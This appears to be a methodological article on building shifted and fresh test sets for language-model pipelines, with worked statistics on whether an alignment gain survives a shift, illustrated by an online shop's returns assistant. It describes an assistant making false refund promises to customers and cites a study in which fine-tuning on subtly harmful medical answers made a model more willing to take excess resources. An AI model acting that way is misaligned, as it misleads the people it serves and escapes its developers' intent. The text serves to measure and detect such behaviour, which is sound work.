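# Constructing shifted and fresh test sets for LLM pipelines

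## What a pipeline is, and how a test set can be shifted or fresh

A pipeline is a language model together with the prompts, retrieval, tools, filters and other models that produce the final behavior. The chatbot on a company's website is usually a pipeline. The model writes the reply, but a search program finds the documents it works from, and another program may block the reply before the customer sees it. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues observed in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with several components. Researchers often use "compound AI system" and "language model pipeline" interchangeably, according to the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025). The code and prompts around the models are called the scaffold. They determine what input each model receives, which tools it can use and how the models'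 outputs are combined.

Developers keep changing their pipelines to stop unwanted behavior such as lying to users or leaking private data. They check each change on a test set, a collection of inputs with an oracle (a rule, program, person or model) that decides whether each response is acceptable. The alignment gain is how much the change lowers the rate of unwanted behavior compared with the same system without it. But developers tend to tune a change on inputs much like those in the test set, so a clear gain there may be brittle, meaning that it shrinks or vanishes on other inputs.

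Testers use two kinds of test set to look for brittle gains. In a shifted set, the inputs or conditions differ in a stated way from those the developers worked with. In a fresh set, the items and answers were unavailable to the model, its developers and its tools before the test.

### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days. A customer writes, "I bought this kettle five weeks ago and never opened it. Can I send it back for a refund?" The shop's assistant handles the message in four steps.

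1. A search program retrieves the returns policy and puts it into the prompt.
2. The model calls an order tool, which returns the purchase date and the price.
3. The model drafts an answer.
4. A safety check, run by a second model, compares the draft with the policy. It either releases the draft or passes the conversation to an employee.

The correct answer is a polite no. Suppose the assistant promises a refund anyway in 20% of such cases, mostly when customers insist. If the developers reduce the rate of false promises to 5%, the alignment gain is 15 percentage points. Retention is the share of that gain that remains on a shifted set. Task success is separate, because an assistant that refused every request would make no false promises but would fail every customer with a valid claim.

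The closest research counterpart is a simulated bank that Shi, Zytek and colleagues built for *τ-Knowledge* (2026). An agent serves simulated customers using 698 policy and product documents, and an average task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's policy and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it. The oracle measures task success by comparing the final state of the bank's database with a target state, so an agent that makes a false promise in the chat still passes if the database is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy violations and unfinished transactions among the realistic failures in customer-service tests. An alignment test of the shop's assistant would need an oracle that also checks the replies.

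The developers can try to prevent the false promises by changing any of four parts of the pipeline. They can change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on conversations in which people rated honest refusals above pleasing falsehoods. They can add a line to the prompt that forbids the model from promising anything before it compares the purchase date with the policy. They can restrict retrieval to current documents. Or they can make the safety check hold back every draft that contains the word "refund" unless the order record supports it.

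Each of these fixes depends on something that a shift can remove. If the fine-tuning conversations were all in English, the fine-tuning may not help when a customer writes in Portuguese. The model may stop following the prompt line forty messages into an argument. Retrieval by date fails when an employee uploads an undated policy, and a check that looks for the word "refund" misses "you'll have your money back by Friday". A shift can also affect a part of the pipeline that none of the fixes changed. If a software update makes the order tool return the delivery date instead of the purchase date, a five-week-old order may look three weeks old. These examples are invented, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list a changed tool schema, an updated document collection and an ambiguous prompt among the things that can undermine an otherwise capable model.

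### Why a test of the model does not settle how the system behaves

Suppose a tester takes the model out of the pipeline, pastes the right policy and order record into its prompt, sends 500 messages and finds no false promises. In January the shop cuts its returns window to 14 days, but the old policy stays in the search index. A customer asks about a refund on day 20. The search program retrieves the old policy, the model applies it correctly, and the safety check compares the draft with the same old policy and releases it. The customer receives a false promise even though every component would have passed its own test.

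Pan and colleagues describe the same pattern in a maintenance assistant. The assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no component appears to have failed when examined on its own. They also cite a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

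A model test can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. If a model drafts a false promise in 20% of cases and a later check catches nine in ten of them, a false promise reaches the customer in only 2% of cases. That calculation assumes the check's misses are independent of the model's mistakes, which they aren't when both rely on the same outdated document. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that testers cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of components.

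Software engineers have long accepted evidence about components, plus a limited set of integration tests, as support for claims about a whole system. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that agents make this practice harder to justify, because their failures often arise from interactions among planner, memory, tools and users. They base this argument on synthesis rather than measurement, but they also counted the topics of the 262 papers they mapped. Of these, 105 dealt mainly with behavior and only 14 with whether a system stays valid over time, which is the problem raised by the shop's January policy change.

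Results from Shi and colleagues give some evidence that no single component determines the outcome, though they concern task success. When agents had to find the documents themselves, the best system tested in early 2026 completed about 26% of the tasks. When the testers supplied the right documents, the best result, from a different model, was still only about 40%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results show that those systems would have failed most of the tasks even with perfect retrieval.

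Deployed behavior therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the context of use, which includes who the users are, what they ask for and who supervises the system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behavior as a function of these three variables. Testing the model alone is still useful because it is inexpensive and repeatable, and it helps locate a fault after the whole system has failed. But the result of any test, whether of the model or the whole pipeline, is established only for the conditions of that test. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, since the old evidence may no longer be valid.

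### Three kinds of shift

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a change in the data between training and deployment. For a pipeline, the data that shift is measured against has to include both the training data and the messages that the developers looked at while they wrote the prompt and adjusted the safety check.

A little notation helps here. Write *x* for what the system receives and *y* for the correct behavior. Then

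p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often each input turns up and p(y | x) is what counts as correct once that input has arrived. Either factor can change.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct behavior for each input stays the same. For example, if a customer asks the kettle question in a hurried message full of typing errors, the correct answer is still no.

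**A changed rule about what is correct.** The inputs stay the same, but p(y | x) changes. When the shop cuts its window from 30 days to 14, the right answer to a customer who writes on day 20 changes from yes to no, even though the message is the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives an example from review classification, where "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The tester has to update the oracle to match the new rule, or the test will penalize correct answers.

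The same review describes making this kind of shift tractable by adding an indicator of the domain or task to the input. In a pipeline, the policy document can serve as that indicator. If the model receives the new policy, *x* has changed but the rule to follow the current policy has not, so the model has a fair chance of answering correctly. If the developers wrote "30 days" into the prompt or trained it into the weights, the model has no such chance, and the error reflects a real fault in the pipeline's design.

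**Inputs can be of a kind never seen before.** *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift, the appearance of classes absent from training. For example, a widow asks the shop to cancel her late husband's orders and refund them to her own account. No policy covers the case, nobody on the team thought of it, and the right behavior is probably to fetch an employee. It is hard to establish that a model trained on much of the internet has never seen a given kind of input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference from the training data without verifying it, sometimes because the data is not public. Developers can at least verify that their own development set contained no such inputs.

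Two of these changes can happen at once. If the shop opens in a second country, both the customers and the consumer law are new, and we can't tell which of them caused a bad result there. Plain words are better than the technical names where they will do, because researchers use the same name for different things. "Concept shift" means a changed rule in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and new classes in the survey by Tamang and colleagues. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "label shift" for both reweighted classes and mislabeled data, among other things.

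### Shifted is not the same as fresh

A test set is fresh if the system has not been exposed to its items or answers through training, development or retrieval during the test. Such exposure is called contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that prior access is harmful only when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed capability. The assistant's job includes finding the returns policy, so retrieving it is not contamination, but retrieving a file with the test's answers is.

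*Test of Time* (2025) notes that training data can contain exact copies of test items, near-duplicates, and material derived from the items. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) deals with agents that come across a benchmark's questions or answers on the web during the test. Contamination during development is easier to overlook. An engineer who reads a failed test item and adds a line to the prompt to fix it has contaminated the test set, even though the model is unchanged.

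According to Angulo and colleagues, a private test set keeps only the items themselves out of training data. If the tester writes private items from the shop's public returns page, that page may have been in the model's training data, and the model may answer from memory instead of from the retrieved document.

Shift and freshness vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Exposed items | Fresh items |
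|---|---|---|
| **Same kind as the development set** | The kettle question, exactly as published in a public test set | A new question about a toaster bought 40 days ago, written last week and kept private |
| **Shifted** | The published kettle question, paraphrased as an angry message with typing errors | A new private question, asked after the order tool has changed its output format |

Researchers disagree about the mixed cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count a reworded public item as contamination, though they acknowledge that this is debated because recall is hard to tell from reasoning. Angulo and colleagues also count the toaster question, a new item on an old template, as contamination if the pattern is so common in training data that the model can bypass the intended reasoning. By the definition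 used here, the toaster question is fresh because neither it nor its answer was available beforehand, but it is a weak test of whether a gain generalizes.

Testers who fill three of the cells can separate the effect of exposure to the published items from the effect of the shift, which a single comparison mixes together. Suppose the rate of false promises is 5% on the published items, 6% on fresh items of the same kind and 18% on fresh shifted items. Exposure then explains very little of the increase, and the shift explains most of it. If the rates were 5%, 17% and 18%, the low rate on the published items would be mostly due to familiarity with the test. A tester who had only the published items and a paraphrase of them could not tell these two cases apart. This inference holds only if the sets are equally difficult. Chen and colleagues warn that a transformation that makes items harder will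 lower scores even without contamination, and that nobody has a general way to measure difficulty.

### How testers build such sets, and what they can learn

There are four main ways to build these test sets. Perturbation changes one stated feature of existing items or of their surroundings, such as the wording of a message or the format of a tool's output. In adversarial generation, people or programs write inputs meant to make the system fail. A temporal split divides items by date, usually at the model's training cutoff, so the later items should not be in its training data. Scheduled renewal replaces the items at regular intervals, before the old ones have had much time to leak.

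Perturbing existing items shifts a test set but doesn't make it fresh, while a temporal split or a renewal may make it fresh without shifting it much. Whatever the method, somebody has to check the new items. Chen and colleagues report on LatestEval, a reading test that a language model generates from recent news and similar texts. Human annotators found that about 10% of its samples were unfaithful to the source or could not be answered. That error rate could hide a difference of a few points between two versions of the shop's assistant.

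The choice of method depends on what the tester wants to learn. Controlled perturbation can establish a cause. If two sets of runs differ only in the name of one field in the order tool, and false promises triple over enough repetitions to rule out chance, the name is responsible. A deliberate search for failures gives a lower bound on the worst case, but doesn't show how often ordinary customers would encounter it. Leakage audits estimate how much of a good score came from prior exposure to the test. Tests divided by date can reveal change over time, although the customers, the policies and the difficulty of the items may all have changed in the same period. To measure how often failures occur in use, the tester needs a sample of the shop's real conversations. Such a sample might show that the pipeline sends a false promise in three conversations in a thousand, but it can seldom show why,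 because the wording, the customer and the retrieved documents all differ between conversations.

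## Measuring whether an alignment gain survives a shift

Suppose the shop's improved assistant makes false promises in 5% of its replies on the original test set and 21% on a shifted set. The fix may have failed, or the shifted messages may be harder for every version of the assistant, including the one without the fix. To find out, the tester can run the old version on the same shifted messages. If it makes false promises in 30% of its replies, the fix still prevents some of them.

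A good score can mislead in the same way. If the improved assistant scores 5% on both sets but the old version scores only 6% on the shifted set, the fix contributes almost nothing there, even though the improved assistant's scores match. The low rate comes from easy messages.

### The four-cell design

To separate the effect of the fix from the difficulty of the messages, the tester measures the system with and without the fix on both sets.

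| | Original set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the fix** | 20% | 30% |
| **With the fix** | 5% | 21% |
| **Alignment gain** | 15 points | 9 points |

The gain shrank by 15 − 9 = 6 points, and retention is 9 / 15 = 60%. The improved assistant's rate rose by 16 points between the sets. Of those, 10 points are due to extra difficulty, because the old version's rate also rose by 10, and the other 6 are lost gain.

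Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, filled the same four cells with a deliberately harmful intervention. Kaplan fine-tuned two versions of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, one with only correct answers and one in which three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful. Both versions then answered questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed. The harmful training lowered the share of aligned answers by 1.2 points, which is within the noise, when the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on, and by 30.4 points when it was switched off.

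The version trained on correct answers also did worse without reasoning, falling from about 97% aligned to 88%. The harmfully trained version fell by about 38 points. A tester who looked only at that version could not have known that about 9 of those points came from switching off the reasoning.

Only the fix and the shift may differ across the four cells. Even the hardware can matter, since Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The cells also need a common measure. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested ordering safety-training examples from easy to hard. On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, they measured how often the model gave a safe response a higher probability than an unsafe one. On outside benchmarks, they measured how often it gave harmful answers. Both measures are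 reasonable, but dividing one by the other doesn't give retention.

A less obvious problem is that the oracle's errors can make a gain appear to shrink. Suppose the true rates on the shifted set are 50% without the fix and 35% with it, so the full gain of 15 points has survived. If the oracle is an automated judge that catches every false promise in the original set but misses 40% of those in the shifted set, it will report 30% and 21%, as in the table, and the apparent loss will be entirely due to the judge's errors.

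Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. This is true if the judge wrongly adds the same number of violations to both versions, but if it misses a fixed share of violations, the measured gain shrinks by that share. Misses are common. Kaplan's own classifier of medical advice, for example, recognized only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. The best protection is to have people label a sample of replies from each of the four cells.

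### How many items the comparison needs

With 400 independent items in each cell, is the loss of 6 points real or could it be chance? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. A rate *p* measured on *n* independent items then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The difference between the gains combines four independent rates, so their variances add:

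- 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.1600
- 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.2100
- 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659

The total is 0.5834. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the result, is

√(0.5834 / 400) = 0.0382, or 3.82 points

and the 95% interval is 1.96 × 3.82 ≈ 7.5 points on either side. The loss could be anywhere from −1.5 to 13.5 points. As zero lies inside that range, the test hasn't established that the fix lost anything.

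The same 1,600 replies do show that the fix works on both sets. The gain is 15 ± 4.5 points on the original set and 9 ± 6 on the shifted one. That is 60% retention, but the estimate is very uncertain. Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval around a ratio, gives a range from about 20% to 112%. Readers need this range as well as the 60% estimate.

To plan a test, the tester chooses the smallest loss worth finding and how often the test should find it. The usual choice is 80% of the time (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the formula is

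n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5834 / 0.06² ≈ 1,270 items per cell.

With 400 items per cell, the tester would detect a true loss of 6 points about 35% of the time. The smallest loss the test would detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or 10.7 points. About 72 items per cell would be enough to detect the original 15-point gain. So a test large enough to show that a fix works can be far too small to show that it works less well elsewhere. I expect this is usually the case, because a partial loss is smaller than the gain and the estimate includes noise from four cells instead of two.

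### Points, proportions and the floor

The fix removed 75% of the false promises on the original set (15 of 20 points) and 30% on the shifted set (9 of 30). Measured as a proportion, the loss is much larger, and 400 items per cell are enough to establish it. The fix left 25% of the false promises on the original set and 70% on the shifted set. The ratio of these shares is 2.8, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 4.8, where a ratio of 1 would mean no loss.

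So the same data show a clear loss in proportions but no clear loss in points, because the two scales use different standards for whether a gain holds. In points, the gain holds if the fix still prevents 15 false promises per hundred cases on the shifted set. In proportions, it holds if the fix still prevents three quarters of the false promises, which is 22.5 per hundred on this harder set, or 150% retention in points. Points are the natural choice if the shop wants to know how many customers the fix protects. Proportions make more sense if the fix acts as a filter that should catch the same share of bad drafts wherever they occur.

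The choice between absolute and proportional cuts can also change the conclusion readers draw from published results. Kumar and colleagues report that their method cut harmful answers by 22.2 points for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data and by 12.1 points for common kinds. But the starting rates were 29.7% and 16.5%, so the proportional cuts were nearly equal, at 75% and 73%. A tester should pick the scale before seeing the results, and publish the starting and final rates for both groups so that readers can calculate the cuts on the other scale.

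Both scales work poorly when the system without the fix rarely fails. Suppose the shifted set consists of polite messages to which the old assistant makes false promises only 2% of the time. A perfect fix could gain only 2 points there, so this floor effect would limit retention to at most 13%. The proportional measure doesn't have this limit, but it needs far more data. To detect a fall from 2% to 0.5%, the tester would need about 860 items in each of the two shifted cells.

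Kumar and colleagues encountered a floor effect when they repeated their comparison on models that already had safety training. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, those models gave harmful answers at most 0.2% of the time under ordinary training, which left "very little headroom" for a better method. The same problem occurs at the top of a scale. In Kaplan's reasoning-on tests, 97% of the replies from the model trained on correct advice already had the highest of seven grades, so finer grading couldn't reveal much.

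Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model's initial score is away from both ends of the scale. Keeping only the items that the old system failed in order to do this can exaggerate the gain from a fix. Some of those failures were due to chance, so both the old system and any new one will do better on them in a second run. If the tester uses the selection run as the baseline, they will attribute this improvement to the fix. Running the old system again on the selected items and using that run as the baseline avoids this error.

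### Pairing, repeated runs and clusters

The calculation above assumed four separate groups of 400 messages. Testers can usually do better by giving the same messages to both versions of the system. Some messages are hard for both versions, and comparing the two replies to one message removes that shared difficulty from the noise. In Miller's notation, for versions A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

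so the variance falls whenever the two versions tend to fail on the same items.

Suppose the fix removes 64 of the 80 false promises on the original set and introduces 4 new ones. On the shifted set it removes 50 of 120 and introduces 14. The four rates are the same as before. The variance for each set is now the share of messages whose result changed, minus the square of the gain:

- Original: 68/400 − 0.15² = 0.1475
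- Shifted: 64/400 − 0.09² = 0.1519

The interval shrinks from ±7.5 to ±5.4 points even with half as many distinct messages, so a loss of 6 points is just distinguishable from zero. If every shifted message is a rewritten version of an original one, the tester can pair all four cells and calculate the difference between the gains for each message. Newer items have no matching originals, so the tester can pair only the versions of the system.

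**Repeated runs.** Most pipelines give different replies to the same message from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan checked for this by running every system twice and comparing the runs, which is called a null test because the true difference is zero. On the questions about resources, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. Without this check, a tester may mistake a difference of that size for a lost gain.

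Averaging several replies to each message reduces this noise up to a point. In an example by Miller, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test. The tester should average the replies to each message, then treat the message as one item. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it changes the system being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

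If the fix involves training, its results can vary with the random seed. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times with different seeds. For one model, the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 10 points across the three runs. More test items wouldn't reduce that variation. A tester who trains only once learns about the resulting model but little about the training method.

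**Clusters.** Rewriting messages is a cheap way to make a test set look large. Suppose a tester has 400 prompts and writes five paraphrases of each, for 2,000 items. If an assistant makes a false promise in reply to one paraphrase, it will probably do so for the others, so they don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. With *m* items in each cluster and a correlation ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

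1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4

The 2,000 paraphrases therefore provide about as much information as 2,000 / 3.4 ≈ 588 independent items. Unlimited paraphrases would raise that to only 400 / 0.6 ≈ 667, so the tester would do better to write new prompts.

In the worked example, a tester who runs 2,000 such paraphrases in each cell and treats them as independent would measure a loss of 6 ± 3.3 points, which looks well established. The correct interval is 6 ± 6.2 points, which still includes zero.

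The effect can be large. Miller found that correcting for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Kaplan had a language model write six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and measured design effects between 0.9 and 3.0. In a pipeline, messages that depend on the same policy document or come from the same simulated customer can also form clusters, because they may fail together. The tester can account for clustering by calculating the interval from whole clusters, for instance by repeatedly drawing clusters at random with replacement and recalculating the difference each time.

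### Showing that a gain held

A result of "no significant loss" is poor evidence that a fix survived the shift, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant loss. In the worked example, the tester found no significant loss, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 13 of the 15 points.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the gain held. Before the test, the tester states the largest difference between the gains that would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction. The tester can claim that the gain held if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) For the original 400 items per cell, the 90% interval runs from about −0.3 to 12.3 points, so the test was too small to show either that the gain shrank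 or that it held.

Showing that a gain held takes a lot of data. If the true rates on the shifted set were 30% and 15%, so that the whole gain survived, the tester would need about 1,870 independent items per cell to have an 80% chance of proving equivalence within 5 points. Pairing would lower that number. A tester who cares only about losses can drop the lower limit of −5, which only rules out a bigger gain on the shifted set. To claim at least 80% retention, the tester can check that the shifted gain minus 0.8 times the original gain is reliably above zero, which avoids dividing by the original gain, itself an uncertain estimate.

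Two results from Kaplan show why the distinction matters. With reasoning on, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers differed from the one trained on correct answers by −1.2 points (90% interval −2.9 to +0.9). With reasoning off, a model trained on one-quarter harmful answers differed by −4.7 points (interval −9.2 to +0.3). Neither difference is significant at the usual level, but the first result rules out a change of more than about 3 points, apart from any variation between servers, while the second is compatible with a drop of 9 points.

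Kaplan acknowledges that the 5-point reference margin wasn't fixed before the measurements, which is a weakness because a margin chosen afterward can always be made wide enough to fit the results. An equivalence result also applies only to the conditions tested. The model that stayed within 3 points with reasoning on lost 30 points with reasoning off.

An average can also hold steady while one kind of behavior gets worse. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change across seven kinds of alignment question taken together, but the aligned rate on questions about resources fell by about 18 points. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared top models on ten public leaderboards, which mostly concern task success. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one simple check, such as winning on most of the tasks or keeping its lead when a few datasets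 were removed. Testers can apply the second check to retention by leaving out one group of items at a time, since a result that depends on a single group is suspect.

### Checking that the set has shifted

All of this presupposes that the shifted set differs from the original one. A tester who asks a language model for "more varied" customer messages may get the old ones back in slightly different words, and the retention figure would then say very little. The classifier two-sample test is a way to check. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps:

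1. Label every original item 0 and every shifted item 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier has nothing to learn and its accuracy stays near 50%. With *n* held-out items, the standard error of the accuracy under guessing is 1/(2√n). For 400 held-out items that is 2.5 points, so an accuracy above about 54% is evidence of a difference. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training items, which leaves fewer to hold out. Paraphrases of one prompt should all go into either the training set or the held-out set, or the classifier may succeed by recognizing prompts it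 has already seen.

Kumar and colleagues used this test to compare their training prompts with three safety benchmarks. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the embeddings. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen benchmark prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. When they ran the same test on two halves of the training data, the AUC was 0.503. This control is worth copying because it shows that the test doesn't separate prompts drawn from the same data.

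These figures leave little doubt that the benchmarks differ from the training data, but they don't establish whether the difference matters for alignment. A classifier can use anything that distinguishes the sets, including length, punctuation or how often requests start with "Write". If the tester adds "Kind regards" to every shifted message, a classifier that reads the text will separate the sets almost perfectly, even though the assistant may behave exactly as before. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest checking which features the classifier relies on and which items it is most confident about, which will often expose such a trivial cue.

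The benchmark results show that a higher AUC needn't mean a larger loss. AdvBench was the easiest of the three sets to tell from the training data, yet for two of the three models it was also where ordinary safety training reduced harmful answers the most. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

A shift can also matter a great deal when the classifier detects no difference. The shop's shorter returns window changes the right answers but not the customers' messages, so a two-sample test on those messages would give an AUC of about 0.5. The tester could detect this shift by including the policy document in the classifier's input. Kaplan's models, however, received the same questions with reasoning on and off. Only that setting changed, so no comparison of the inputs could have revealed a difference.

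## Experiments that reword or reformat the prompt

The simplest way to shift a test set is to make the same requests in different ways. Customers of the shop will ask the kettle question in their own words, misspell it or write it in another language, and a developer may rearrange the system prompt. These meaning-preserving perturbations leave the correct answer unchanged, so the tester can reuse the oracle from the original set.

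The main published experiments of this kind measured task accuracy or answer consistency, not alignment gains. They are still useful for testing alignment because they show how to build prompt variants and how easily a mistake in a variant or the scoring can be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

### From one prompt to a set of variants

1. Choose what may vary and keep everything else fixed. Candidates include wording, spelling, language, the order of sentences, separators such as colons and line breaks, and the labels of answer options. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, separate changes that a user can make, such as a typing error in a support request, from changes to the prompt template, which only developers control.
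2. Generate candidates. Fixed rules work well for layout and order, and language models for paraphrases and synonyms. For changes of grammar, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a parser to find sentences where the change was possible and a language model to carry it out.
3. Check that each candidate keeps the meaning and the correct answer, and drop those that don't.
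4. Remove duplicates. Language models sometimes return the original text unchanged, and Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, filter out such copies before testing.
5. Draw a random sample from what remains before looking at any results, and report the results for the whole sample.

Turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one changes the task as well as the wording, and safety scores can differ between the two forms.

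When testers try many wordings, the worst result is partly bad luck. Suppose the assistant makes false promises in exactly 5% of cases under every wording, and a tester tries ten wordings, each on a separate set of 400 messages. Each measured rate will have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates will average about 3.4 points, even though the wording has no effect. Looking for the worst wording is a reasonable way to find out how badly a system can fail, but the tester then has to measure that wording again on new messages.

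### Checking that the meaning survives

The original kettle question was "I bought this kettle five weeks ago and never opened it. Can I send it back for a refund?" Here are four variants.

| Change | Message | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "It's five weeks since I bought this kettle, and the box is still sealed. Could I return it and get my money back?" | Still no |
| Reformatted | "KETTLE. Bought: five weeks ago. Opened: never. QUESTION: can I send it back for a refund?" | Still no |
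| Translated | "Comprei esta chaleira há cinco semanas e nunca abri a caixa. Posso devolvê-la e receber um reembolso?" | Still no |
| Reworded badly | "I bought this kettle five weeks ago and it has never opened. Can I send it back for a refund?" | Possibly yes |

The last variant fails the check. "It has never opened" describes a stuck lid, and a customer with a faulty kettle may be entitled to a refund after the 30 days. Yet the variant keeps the product, the number of weeks, the question and almost every word of the original, so a program that compares words would accept it, as would one that checks only that the numbers and question marks remain.

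Zhang and Guo use a program like that for variants that only change order or layout, where it's adequate. For paraphrases and synonyms, they use a language model that accepts a variant only if correct solutions to both versions give the same answer. Pipeline testers should apply the same standard by asking whether a correct assistant, given the same policy and order record, would give both messages the same answer. This is stricter than asking whether the messages sound alike.

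The three good variants don't test the shop's fixes equally hard. The safety check that looks for the word "refund" has a fair chance of working on the reformatted message, but the other two variants may lead to replies that say "money back" or *reembolso* instead, which the check would miss.

Published test sets contain failures like the stuck lid. Kostić and colleagues told a language model to replace words with synonyms but keep technical terms. In their own example, a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the model replaced the names of two theories with phrases that aren't names of theories. The correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit".

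Errors in an instruction can do more damage than errors in one item, because they affect every item that uses the instruction. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report withdrawing an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template had reversed the meaning of the answers, so a model that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. They now run an automatic audit, which requires that two templates allow the same answers, don't ask opposite questions, use the vocabulary of the task and aren't near-copies. They acknowledge that the audit can't prove two instructions ask for the same judgment, and no independent person or model has reviewed their 40 pairs of instructions.

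Someone who reads both languages needs to check translations. Bogavelli and colleagues had linguists check the translated prompt templates, but they used a language model to translate the support cases, and nobody checked those translations.

Even a small share of bad variants can distort the measured rate of a rare behavior. Suppose 5% of the variants go wrong as the stuck lid did, and the improved assistant correctly offers those customers a refund. If the oracle's expected answer is still a refusal, it will count each offer as a false promise, and the reported rate will rise from 5% to almost 10%. The best protection is to have people read a random sample of variants without knowing how any system responded.

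### How far a score can move with the format

One way to avoid most of this trouble is to change only the prompt's layout, not its words. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) does this with FormatSpread, a program that estimates how much a model's accuracy depends on layout.

FormatSpread starts from a hand-written grammar of prompt formats. A format consists of fields joined by a string such as a line break, and each field has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a blank for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the joining strings, the capitals in a descriptor and the way a list of options is numbered or bracketed, but not the descriptors' words. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE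 - … ANSWER - …". A few extra rules exclude odd layouts, such as a line break inside each field when the fields themselves share a line.

The format spread is the best accuracy across equivalent formats minus the worst. Measuring it exactly is expensive, since 320 formats on 1,000 examples each would take 320,000 evaluations for a single task. Sclar and colleagues reduce the cost with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality:

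1. Give every format a probability distribution over its true accuracy, based on a prior guess.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples.
4. Update that format's distribution. If the prior is Beta(α, β), it becomes Beta(α + successes, β + failures).
5. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then use the other half to look for the lowest accuracy in the same way.

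When searching for the best format, Thompson sampling soon stops testing formats that do badly early on. With 51,200 evaluations, the best and worst formats it found had a spread within 1 point of the true spread across all 320 formats, while dividing the evaluations equally came within 4 points.

On 53 tasks with 320 formats each, Llama-2-70B had a median spread of 0.171, or 17.1 points of accuracy, and a maximum of 0.876. For GPT-3.5 the median was 0.064 and the maximum 0.562. The two models were scored differently, so we can't conclude from these figures that GPT-3.5 was steadier. For Llama, the program checked which permitted answer had the highest probability. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so the program checked whether the reply began with the right answer.

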